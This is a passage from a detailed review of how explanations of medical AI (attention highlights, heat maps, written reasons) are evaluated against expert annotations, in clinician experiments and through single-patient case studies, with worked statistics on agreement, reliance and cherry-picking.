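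Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *MDACE*, published the first open dataset of marked text evidence for medical codes. Professional billing coders marked the words that supported the codes in 302 patients' charts from MIMIC-III. One team marked enough evidence to justify each code. A second team, which coded doctors' fees, tried to mark all the evidence in 52 of the charts. The marks therefore show what justifies a bill, which may differ from what a doctor would call the best sign of a disease.

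The coders often disagreed at first. Before the main work, two coders from each team independently marked the same three charts. Cheng and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Team | Alpha before discussion | Alpha after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence for each code | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| All evidence | 0.24 | 0.96 |

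Some coders had marked the same fact in different places, and some had skipped codes that don't affect the bill. One coder on the second team lacked experience. The coders then reviewed each other's marks, and a supervisor settled the remaining disagreements. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which uses the dataset to test language models, cites only the agreement after this review. That agreement shows that the coders could reach a consensus, but the agreement before review is a better guide to how closely one expert's marks match another's, and so to how well a model could be expected to do.

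Cheng and colleagues then compared the marks with the attention weights of CAML and EffectiveCAN, a later convolutional model. They highlighted every word whose weight exceeded a threshold and calculated an F1 score, which is high only if the highlights cover most of the marked words and few others.

| Highlights | F1, same words in the same place | F1, same words anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 21 | 29 |
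| EffectiveCAN's attention | 36 | 48 |
| EffectiveCAN's attention, trained on the marks | 43 | 57 |

The second column is higher because a summary may mention hypertension four times while the coder marks only one of those mentions. A model that highlights a different mention gets no credit in the first column.

CAML's scores are averages of three training runs, one of which did much better than the other two. The average was 21 points, with a standard deviation of 12. A physician who reviewed CAML's highlights might therefore reach a different conclusion if the developers retrained the model.

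Training the attention weights on the marked evidence raised the agreement by seven to nine points but barely changed the accuracy of the predicted codes. The highlights became more plausible, but the agreement score does not show whether the model relied on the highlighted words any more than before.

Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, obtained highlights of similar or better quality without training the model on marked evidence. They trained it to be less sensitive to small changes in its input and introduced AttInGrad, which multiplies each word's attention weight by a score based on the word's gradient. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) points out that they still used some marked evidence to choose the threshold for highlighting a word.

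Beckh and colleagues examined the highlights of two of these models in detail. In about 80% of cases, the better model highlighted at least one word that the coders had marked. When a model highlighted none of the marked words, two of the researchers judged that its highlights still meant the same thing as the marked words about half the time. These two researchers had only basic medical knowledge and judged from the words alone.

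The models also highlighted drugs as evidence for diagnoses, such as the antiviral acyclovir for shingles. Beckh and colleagues object that a drug should not be the main reason for a diagnosis, since doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. This is a reasonable comment on plausibility, but a model could easily learn to predict shingles from acyclovir, and an accurate explanation would then have to highlight the drug. Scoring that highlight as an error would penalise the explanation for a fault in the model.

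The scores also cover the wrong set of predictions. The better model had predicted the correct code in only 374 of the 586 test cases, so the other 212 highlights were for codes it had not predicted. Codes that it predicted wrongly had no marked evidence, so nobody could score their highlights. A convincing highlight could do the most harm in those cases, because it might lead a coder to accept an error.

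*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) adds a newer set of marked evidence than *MDACE*, based on MIMIC-IV and the current coding system, and tests attention-based models for both faithfulness and plausibility. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) still uses the *MDACE* marks to score evidence quoted by a language model. The model's quotations overlapped with the coders' marks in 74.5% of cases, or 54.2% when the shared words had to make up more than half of all the words in either passage. More than 98% of the quotations appeared word for word in the record. That rules out most invented evidence, but a model can quote a real sentence that had no influence on its answer.

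### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Radiologists can mark evidence by drawing around it. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) used such outlines to test seven heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. They applied the methods to convolutional networks that detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew their own, which showed how closely the two groups of experts agreed.

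All seven methods were significantly worse at locating the findings than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 27% lower than the radiologists'. The rate at which the map's brightest point fell inside the outline was 29% lower. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% lower. But Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung.

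The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM may have misrepresented what the network used, or the network may have recognised these patients by something else in the image, which the map showed correctly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the poor localisation comes from the model or the heat map. Removing the device from the image and running the network again would help to distinguish the two.

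*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* shows that maps can look good but do badly in a test of the model. The researchers kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that each map ranked highest and measured how well this preserved the network's prediction. A random map scored 0.683, higher than Grad-CAM (0.594) and a related method, ScoreCAM (0.491), although the researchers found the maps from these two methods more focused and understandable than those from the methods that beat them. A second version of the test agreed better with the visual impression, and the researchers advise caution with the first, but it is hard to say which version was right.

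### Twelve specialists and 100 attention maps

*Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification* (Zhao, Hu and Fang, January 2026) improved on the CAML review by using more reviewers. It presents a model that predicts setbacks in the rehabilitation of people with rare diseases. The data covered 2,847 patients with 156 conditions. The attention maps show how much weight the model gave to each type of data, such as laboratory results or nursing notes, in each week.

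Twelve rehabilitation specialists from the participating institutions independently rated 100 randomly selected maps on four scales from 1 to 5.

| Question | Average score | Positive ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the map clinically relevant? | 3.82 | 71.2% | 78.4% |
| Is it consistent with medical knowledge? | 4.01 | 76.8% | 82.6% |
| Can a clinician act on it? | 3.54 | 62.4% | 73.1% |
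| Could it mislead? (lower is better) | 2.31 | 23.6% | 81.2% |

The specialists gave the maps moderate scores and found them more sensible than useful. In nearly a quarter of the ratings, they apparently identified a risk of misleading someone. Reviewers also noticed that the maps sometimes emphasised unexpected features without a clear clinical reason. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the maps would not consistently change clinical reasoning and that readers should interpret them cautiously. Later in the paper, though, they write that the attention weights "offer transparent rationale" for the predictions, a claim their own review does not support.

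The unexpected features deserved a follow-up. A strange highlight might mean that the attention weights misrepresent the model, or that they accurately show a shortcut, such as relying on how often nurses write notes instead of what the notes contain. The specialists could not tell which, but they could tell the researchers which features to remove first in a removal test. This may be the most valuable thing clinicians can contribute to testing faithfulness.

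### What distorts a review

A reviewer who knows that a patient died will probably find a slightly low blood pressure more significant than one who doesn't. The physician in the CAML study had to know the code, because the question was whether the snippet supported it. In a forecasting study, researchers can hide both the prediction and the outcome and ask reviewers which outcome the highlights suggest. They could also tell half the reviewers that the model predicted death and the other half that it predicted survival. If both groups approve of the same highlights, their approval is weak evidence that the highlights support the prediction.

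Marking evidence in advance does not fully solve this problem. After finishing a chart, the *MDACE* coders could look up the hospital's original codes and then search again for evidence they had missed. The second group of radiologists in the X-ray study also knew which findings were present before they drew their outlines.

When a screen presents three entries as the model's reasons, a doctor may look for an explanation that connects them. This is easy with a very sick patient, because low oxygen, poor kidney function and a high heart rate all fit a prediction of death, whether or not the model used them.

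Researchers can measure this effect with decoys, which are highlights that have no connection to the prediction. They mix the decoys with the model's highlights and don't tell the reviewers which are which. The decoys serve as a baseline, like random removal in a removal test. In the rehabilitation study, 76.8% of the ratings for consistency with medical knowledge were positive, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how random maps would have scored.

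Decoy highlights must be believable. Random entries from the whole record make an easy comparison because a reviewer would immediately reject a highlighted postcode. Random abnormal results from the same patient are a much stricter test. Researchers can also use highlights from an untrained copy of the model, or the trained model's highlights for a different outcome. Word matching served as a good decoy in the CAML study, although the researchers included it as a rival method.

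Developers may rate their own model's highlights generously, and so may clinicians who helped build it. Hiding the methods' names and shuffling their order reduces this bias, but the style of a highlight can still reveal which method produced it. For example, a reviewer who had seen a few dozen of the CAML snippets might have noticed that one of the four methods often chose text that repeated words from the code's description.

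A study with only one reviewer cannot measure how much reviewers' ratings differ. Adding reviewers, however, does not make up for having too few cases. If twelve specialists each rate the same 100 maps, they produce 1,200 ratings of only 100 maps, all from one model.

### Agreement beyond chance

With two or more reviewers, researchers can measure how far the ratings depend on who gives them. Simple percentage agreement can look high just because the reviewers approve of nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

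κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each judge whether 100 highlights make clinical sense.

| | Doctor B: sensible | Doctor B: not sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: sensible | 70 | 10 |
| Doctor A: not sensible | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each doctor calls 80% of the highlights sensible, so if they answered at random at those rates, they would both say "sensible" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "not sensible" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 68%:

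κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The doctors achieved only 37.5% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. If each doctor had called half the highlights sensible and they had still agreed on 80 of them, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60. A paper should therefore report the share of positive ratings along with the agreement.

Zhao and colleagues report both but give no kappa for the attention maps and do not define their agreement rate. If it is the share of cases in which two reviewers gave the same positive or negative verdict, chance alone would produce about 64% agreement on consistency with medical knowledge, compared with the 82.6% reported. Kappa would then be roughly 0.5, and slightly lower for the other three questions. This is respectable for a subjective judgement, but much less reassuring than the 82.6% figure alone.

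If clinicians often disagree about which highlights are plausible, a plausibility score depends heavily on who the reviewers are. Closer agreement makes the score a more dependable measure of plausibility, but not of faithfulness. Ten doctors could all approve of highlighting high blood pressure even if it had no effect on the model's estimate.

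## Do the highlights improve clinical decisions?

A doctor can find an explanation plausible and still decide no better with it than without it, so plausibility ratings can't show whether highlights are useful. To find out, researchers have to give clinicians cases with known answers, usually scans or written patient descriptions (vignettes), and record their decisions.

A good experiment has at least three conditions: no AI, the AI's prediction alone, and the prediction with an explanation. Only the difference between the last two measures what the explanation adds, because comparing the explained prediction with no AI also includes the effect of the prediction itself.

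The test cases also have to include some that the AI gets wrong. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that just makes clinicians agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, but they will also follow more of its mistakes (over-reliance). The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice.

Controlled experiments with attention weights on health records are hard to find. Most researchers have tested heat maps or text explanations for images, so their results are only indirect evidence about attention-based highlights.

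### Heat maps that revealed a faulty model

The US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI to be transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review its reasoning. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested whether such a review works. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

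According to the trade publication The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions. Each worked through two vignettes without AI, six with AI and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays rather than attention weights on record entries. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had trained to be biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

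Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%. The table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| AI model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions harmed diagnosis much more than the standard ones helped it. The heat maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased predictions, which was not a significant improvement. Most of the loss was in specificity, so clinicians more often diagnosed a disease that the patient did not have.

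The heat maps accurately showed that the model relied on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice, but the maps did not help them, even though they exposed the model's fault. Perhaps some clinicians saw a highlight on the bones and thought the map was badly drawn, rather than that the model was bad. The study was a web survey of a fairly young group, and training in how to read the maps might have changed the result.

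### Correct advice that clinicians reject

A trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* gives a more favourable picture. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes how 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced participants each looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans without AI, with a prediction alone, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be the same trial and adds that participants completed the conditions in separate sessions, in random order. Neither account explains whether the annotations came from attention or another method.

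When the AI was right, its annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28), compared with no AI. Someone who is right 70% of the time without help would then be right about 81% of the time. But this figure combines the effects of the annotations and the prediction, and it leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong. More relevantly, Gaube and colleagues report, without giving a number, that the explanations reduced under-reliance on the AI and improved performance, especially in difficult cases with bleeding.

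Under-reliance on the AI lowered diagnostic performance more than over-reliance did. This may partly reflect the design, since each participant had 40 chances to reject good advice and only ten to accept bad advice. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance could easily become the larger problem. Still, *Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. They decided on their own before seeing the AI's advice. The advice then raised their accuracy by only two points, and they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

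The annotations did not make the work significantly faster. Participants did find the annotated advice more useful than the plain predictions, particularly the novices.

### Persuasive explanations of skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three types of explanation with the prediction alone: a Grad-CAM heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, and a written justification by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. None used attention weights. Because GPT-4V did not make the prediction, its justifications could sound convincing without describing how the classifier had reached its answer.

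In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed after they saw the AI's advice.

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
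| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written reasons did better overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written reasons would be worse than the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

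In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing the prediction with written reasons raised it by 17.7. The 95% interval for the 8.1-point gap runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better, so the gap could be due to chance. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

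Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but it is weak evidence because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who abandoned her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis would get the same score. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is somewhat better evidence, because the students were more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right.

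The timing of the AI's advice also mattered. When physicians saw it before forming their own opinion, written reasons led to a 19-point increase in the share who were right only when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, although the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Written reasons had one clear benefit for physicians. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had written reasons than when they worked without AI (0.49 against 0.08).

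Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate when they saw predictions with explanations than when they saw predictions alone, and the gain was unrelated to their experience.

### Insulin doses from hospital records

The experiment in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the highlights on a ward because it used hospital patients' health records. The model recommends an insulin dose, and the screen lists the ten items that best explain it, scored with a form of Shapley value that also covers pairs of features. The team preferred this method to attention partly because attention weights can be unstable.

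Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases under three conditions, at least a week apart. The error is the average distance between the dose a clinician chose and the dose a panel of three specialists recommended.

| Assistance | Error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

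The explained advice was significantly better than no AI, but not significantly better than the dose alone. Only the four junior clinicians improved significantly, though both groups became more confident. The clinicians seem to have gone through the conditions in the same order with the same cases, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Eight people are also too few to average out personal differences, and Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues emphasise in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* how much clinicians vary in their trust and reliance.

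In ten of the cases, He and colleagues secretly shuffled the scores among the features to make the explanations faulty. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. But their measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so part of the decline may have been a loss of confidence, which is reasonable when an explanation makes no sense.

The real explanations may not have been entirely faithful either. Without changing the model, He and colleagues had added constraints to the explanation method until three experts agreed that its results made medical sense. This raised the overlap between the experts' most important factors and the explanation's top ten from 58.6% to 80.6%. One constraint reduced the emphasis on missing records. If the dose model does rely on which tests are missing, the constraint could hide this from the doctor.

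### The dispute over false reassurance

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to win clinicians' trust, make an AI's decisions transparent or reduce bias, as many people hope they will. The methods can fail in ways that a doctor cannot detect from a single patient's case. For example, a heat map may cover the right part of a lung without showing what the model responded to there, and the doctor will naturally assume that it was the disease. They recommend thoroughly validating the model instead, on data from its own hospital and from others.

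Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept that some of the concerns are valid but argue that explanations are still central to how people work with medical AI. They argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of human control. Validation measures a model's performance across many patients, so a model that passes could still give one woman an absurd estimate because someone typed her weight as 700 kg. A highlight on her weight would reveal the mistake, but only if the highlight is faithful and the doctor notices it. Jabbour's participants mostly failed to act on a fault that the heat maps showed them.

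*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that an explanation might help a clinician even if it does not reproduce the model's reasoning. It points out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, yet people still rely on those explanations. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with predictions alone.

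That is a substantial gain, but *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), which seems to discuss the same experiment, notes that the radiologists with heat maps overruled wrong predictions less often. The public showed the same pattern in the skin study, where explanations raised average accuracy partly by making people defer to the AI. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection concerns the patient for whom the model is wrong, so a higher average doesn't answer it. Hospitals have little evidence that their staff can catch such errors by looking at highlights.

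The form of an explanation can also change how clinicians use it. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that physicians using a language model for radiology diagnoses got the best results when it explained its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, the format physicians know best, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. In general, clinicians' trust seems not to match the AI's competence very often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, and only 11 reported such a match.

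### What clinicians say they need

Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. All 15 saw three explanations of the same prediction for one patient. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to read. They found Anchors, which gives a simple rule for the prediction, too superficial. They also valued counterfactual explanations because these seemed to suggest what to do. Counterfactual explanations show what would have to be different for the model to predict something else. The interviews recorded only impressions, so they cannot show whether any of the three explanations would have led to better care.

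Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared less about how a system worked than about how to act on its output within their usual routine, and their needs depended on their role. The two studies included 23 clinicians in total, so they can identify needs but not measure how common those needs are.

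Clinicians understandably want guidance on what to do, but using an explanation of the model as that guidance is risky. A counterfactual might show that a patient's estimated risk would fall from 42% to 30% if her sodium were normal. Haas and colleagues warn that deriving treatment from such statements requires care, since correcting her sodium might lower the estimate without helping her heart.

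## Why is one patient weak evidence?

Many papers on attention-based medical models present a single-patient case study, showing the highlights and explaining why they make medical sense, but include no removal test or experiment with clinicians. For example, Chen and colleagues illustrated their heart failure model with two patients, and Zhao and colleagues illustrated their rehabilitation model with one. The highlights in such an example may be accurate, but readers can infer little from them about other patients because the authors could look at the result before deciding to publish it.

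### A heart failure patient and two added drugs

Choi and colleagues demonstrated RETAIN's contribution formula on one person from their test set who had developed heart failure. The person's early visits recorded a skin disorder, a benign growth and the removal of a skin lesion. Later visits recorded an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The recent heart codes contributed most to the estimated risk and the skin codes very little, as a doctor would expect.

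The researchers then ran the model on two altered versions of the record.

| Version of the record | Estimated risk of heart failure |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.2474 |
| Visits in reverse order | 0.090 |
| Two drugs added from day 219 | 0.2165 |

The reversal is a real test because the model recalculated everything. It proves that the order of the visits affected this patient's estimate. A logistic regression on counts of codes would have given the same risk for both orders. But the reversal doesn't show that 0.090 is a better estimate for someone whose heart problems came before their skin problems. Showing that would require counting how many people in a group with that history developed heart failure.

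The added drugs were antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, which doctors prescribe for an irregular heartbeat. Both made negative contributions. The contributions of heart valve disease and the irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank, even though those entries had not changed. Choi and colleagues infer from the lower estimate that "taking proper medications can help the patient in reducing their HF risk".

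The calculation can't support that inference, because it shows only that RETAIN gives this record a lower risk when the two drugs are included. People in the training data who took them may have developed heart failure less often because the drugs worked, because they saw a cardiologist regularly, or because doctors avoided prescribing them to the frailest patients. Some antiarrhythmics can make heart failure worse. A fall of 0.03 in one record also doesn't show that the drugs lower the model's estimate for most patients, since each drug's contribution depends on the rest of the record.

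About 12% of the people in the study had heart failure, so the model's estimate of 0.2474 for this patient was roughly twice the average, though it still meant heart failure was unlikely. The researchers set that 12% by choosing how many healthy people to include, so a doctor could not quote 0.2474 to a patient as their risk.

### A woman with 175,639 data points

In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on the complete records of 216,221 stays at university hospitals in San Francisco and Chicago. The networks predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.95 in San Francisco and 0.93 in Chicago, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for a regression with 28 variables.

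The researchers used the case of one woman with metastatic breast cancer to show how the networks reached their predictions. Her record contained 175,639 data points. A day after admission, the deep learning model estimated her risk of dying at 19.9% and the regression estimated it at 9.3%. She died ten days after admission.

The display highlighted phrases about cancerous and infected fluid around her lungs, her antibiotics, and a nursing score indicating a high risk of pressure ulcers. It also highlighted "pleurx", the trade name of a small chest tube. The regression had relied mainly on albumin, blood urea nitrogen, pulse and white blood cell count. Most readers would probably think the highlights explained why she was in danger better than those variables did.

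The model picked out the highlighted words, which Rajkomar and colleagues stress are "not a manual selection", but someone still had to select the patient.

The highlights also come from different models than the reported AUROCs, which are for an ensemble that combined the outputs of three kinds of model. For the display, the researchers trained attention-based networks on one type of data at a time, such as notes or nursing charts, because the same fact often appears in several places. A network trained only on notes can highlight evidence only in the notes. If the full model had detected her infection from the antibiotic orders and made no use of the notes, the notes-only network would still have highlighted the infection in the notes.

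The paper describes the example as a proof of concept and calls for more research on whether the method works for all predictions, how it affects clinicians' thinking and whether it is useful. Its abstract claims only that neural networks "can be used to identify relevant information from the patient's chart", and one example is enough to show that this is possible. The discussion goes further and suggests that a clinician could use the display to determine whether a prediction is based on credible facts, but one patient doesn't establish that.

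Her death is weak evidence for the prediction itself. If 19.9% was the right estimate, about four out of five patients like her would survive. A death is about twice as likely under an estimate of 19.9% as under one of 9.3%, so hers slightly favours the deep learning model. But the researchers already knew she had died when they published the example.

### The patients nobody saw

Both examples show a patient who had the outcome the model was built to predict. On a ward, such patients are a small minority of the patients a model flags. Rajkomar and colleagues report that an alarm set to catch 80% of deaths in Chicago would require staff to assess 8.0 patients for every death it caught. For the Chicago test set, which had 12,127 stays and 265 deaths, this implies roughly the following numbers.

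| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 212 | 1,484 |
| No alarm | 53 | 10,378 |

The woman with breast cancer is the kind of patient who belongs among the 212. For every such patient, a doctor would see the highlights of seven others who survived. Many of them presumably also had cancer, antibiotics or a chest tube. If their highlights looked just as convincing, the display might accurately show what raised the model's predicted risk, but it wouldn't help the doctor decide which alarms to believe. The 53 missed deaths could be even more instructive, because their highlights might show what had lowered the predicted risk.

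Neither paper states how many patients the researchers looked at before choosing one, or in how many of them the highlights made sense. Without those counts, a reader can't calculate a success rate.

The examples also lack a control. A woman with advanced cancer and infected fluid around her lungs has a record full of alarming entries, and random phrases from her latest notes might have looked relevant too. The researchers could have mixed in random phrases as decoys, or tested whether removing the highlighted phrases changed the prediction more than removing random ones.

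### What one success is worth

Suppose researchers draw one patient at random and find that the highlights make sense. An exact 95% confidence interval shows which success rates across all patients are compatible with that result. When every one of n patients is a success, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is the rate p that solves

pⁿ = 0.025

With one patient, p is 2.5%. If the highlights made sense for only one patient in 40, a random draw would still have a 2.5% chance of picking such a patient.

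| Patients with sensible highlights | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 30 of 30 | 88% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |

Thirty successes out of 30 are fairly good evidence that the highlights usually make sense, though the highlights might still fail for more than one patient in ten. One failure among the 30 would lower the bottom of the interval to 83%. If the successes are doctors' approvals, the interval applies to plausibility and not to faithfulness.

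The intervals also assume that patients are drawn at random. An example is much weaker evidence when researchers searched for a good one. If highlights look sensible in 20% of patients, the chance that they look wrong in all of 20 patients is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, so a search through 20 patients will find at least one good example 98.8% of the time.

| Share of all patients with sensible highlights | Chance of a good example among 1 | Among 5 | Among 20 |
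|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a poor method's highlights make sense in 20% of patients and a good method's in 90%, sensible highlights in one random patient are 4.5 times as likely with the good method, so they are useful evidence. But if researchers search through 20 patients for an example, they are only 1.01 times as likely to find one with the good method. A reader then learns almost nothing from the published example about which method produced it.

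With a large test set, even a very poor method will probably produce at least one example that makes sense. If the highlights had an independent 1% chance of making sense for each of the 265 Chicago patients who died, a search through all of them would have a 93% chance of finding one.

Even a researcher acting in good faith will naturally skip confusing examples when looking for a clear illustration. The researcher can also choose how to display each patient's highlights, which can come from any of several layers or heads and mark three entries or ten. Five patients with four versions of the display each give 20 pictures to choose from, although they are not 20 independent attempts.

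### What a single patient can show

One patient is the right sample when the question is about that patient. If a hospital wants to know why a model gave a particular woman a risk of 42%, it has to examine her record. Results for other patients matter only as evidence that the explanation method can be trusted.

An example is also the quickest way to show what a display looks like and how to read it. RETAIN's formula is easier to follow with a real sequence of visits, and an example of a ward screen lets readers judge its layout, which they can't do from an AUROC.

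Examples can also suggest explanations for odd findings. *Dynamically Extracting Outcome-Specific Problem Lists from Clinical Notes with Guided Multi-Headed Attention* (Lovelace, Hurley and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier model that used the word "daughter" to predict heart disease. Its developers explained that the word usually appeared when a daughter had brought the patient in, which probably indicated old age and poor health. A ranking of words would not have revealed this explanation, but reading a few notes could suggest it. Researchers could then test it on all the patients, for instance by replacing "daughter" with "friend" in their notes.

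Examples from single patients are especially useful for exposing faults. Lovelace and colleagues trained models on intensive care notes to predict, among other outcomes, whether patients would return to intensive care before leaving hospital. For one low-risk patient, an ordinary attention model repeatedly highlighted "discharge instructions". The researchers object that this phrase has no clinical meaning. The highlight might still be faithful, since a patient staff are preparing to send home is unlikely to return to intensive care. Either way, developers can delete the phrase and test whether the prediction changes.

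Lovelace and colleagues' own model first predicts which medical problems a patient has, then combines the scores for those problems into a risk. For one high-risk patient, the problem with the greatest weight was "puncture of vessel". The passages the model attended to as evidence for this problem described a warming blanket for low body temperature and a cream for reddened skin. The model used the same two passages as evidence of a skin ulcer, which at least fits the cream. The label "puncture of vessel" may therefore stand for something else, perhaps intensive nursing care. The researchers list the puncture among the problems driving the patient's risk and do not comment on the mismatch.

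One counterexample can refute a general claim. The reversed record refutes the claim that RETAIN ignores the order of visits. If deleting a highlighted entry leaves one patient's estimate unchanged, then not every highlighted entry affects the prediction on its own, though most may. Critics of attention can choose their examples as carefully as developers do. The film review in which Jain and Wallace moved the attention weight from "waste" to "was" would have been weak evidence without their results for thousands of other texts.

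### Choosing patients by a rule

The simplest remedy is to decide how to choose the patients before anyone sees their highlights. Researchers can draw them at random or set a rule such as "the first 30 patients admitted in March". They should then publish every case, including those whose highlights make no sense.

A purely random sample may contain very few patients with a rare outcome. In the Chicago test set, 30 random stays would include less than one death on average. It is often better to sample separately from each cell of the table above, so that readers see correct alarms, false alarms, missed deaths and correct reassurances. Ten patients from each cell would fit in an appendix.

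Lovelace and colleagues did something similar when they asked four medical experts to rate their model's problem lists. They drew 25 intensive care stays at random, ten from the 5% with the highest predicted risk of readmission and 15 from the rest. Because they grouped the stays by predicted risk, not outcome, wrong predictions had a fair chance of entering the sample. The experts gave the problem lists an average rating of 3.66 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for highlights from the ordinary attention model. Two of the experts were co-authors, but the other two also preferred the lists (3.52 against 2.92).

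Such averages must be corrected before they can describe patients in general, because high-risk stays made up 40% of the sample but only 5% of the population. If the lists scored 4.0 for high-risk patients and 3.0 for everyone else, the sample average would be 3.4, while the average over all stays would be 3.05. This oversampling affects the comparison between the two displays less, since the experts rated both on the same stays.

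Looking at a model's errors can also reveal flaws in the data. Lovelace and colleagues examined their model's 50 most confident predictions of a medical problem that the billing codes didn't record. In 37 of them (74%), the patient did have the problem. That rate can't be applied to all the model's apparent errors, because these were the most confident ones. But the researchers stated how they chose the cases, so readers know what the rate describes.

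### Summaries of the whole test set

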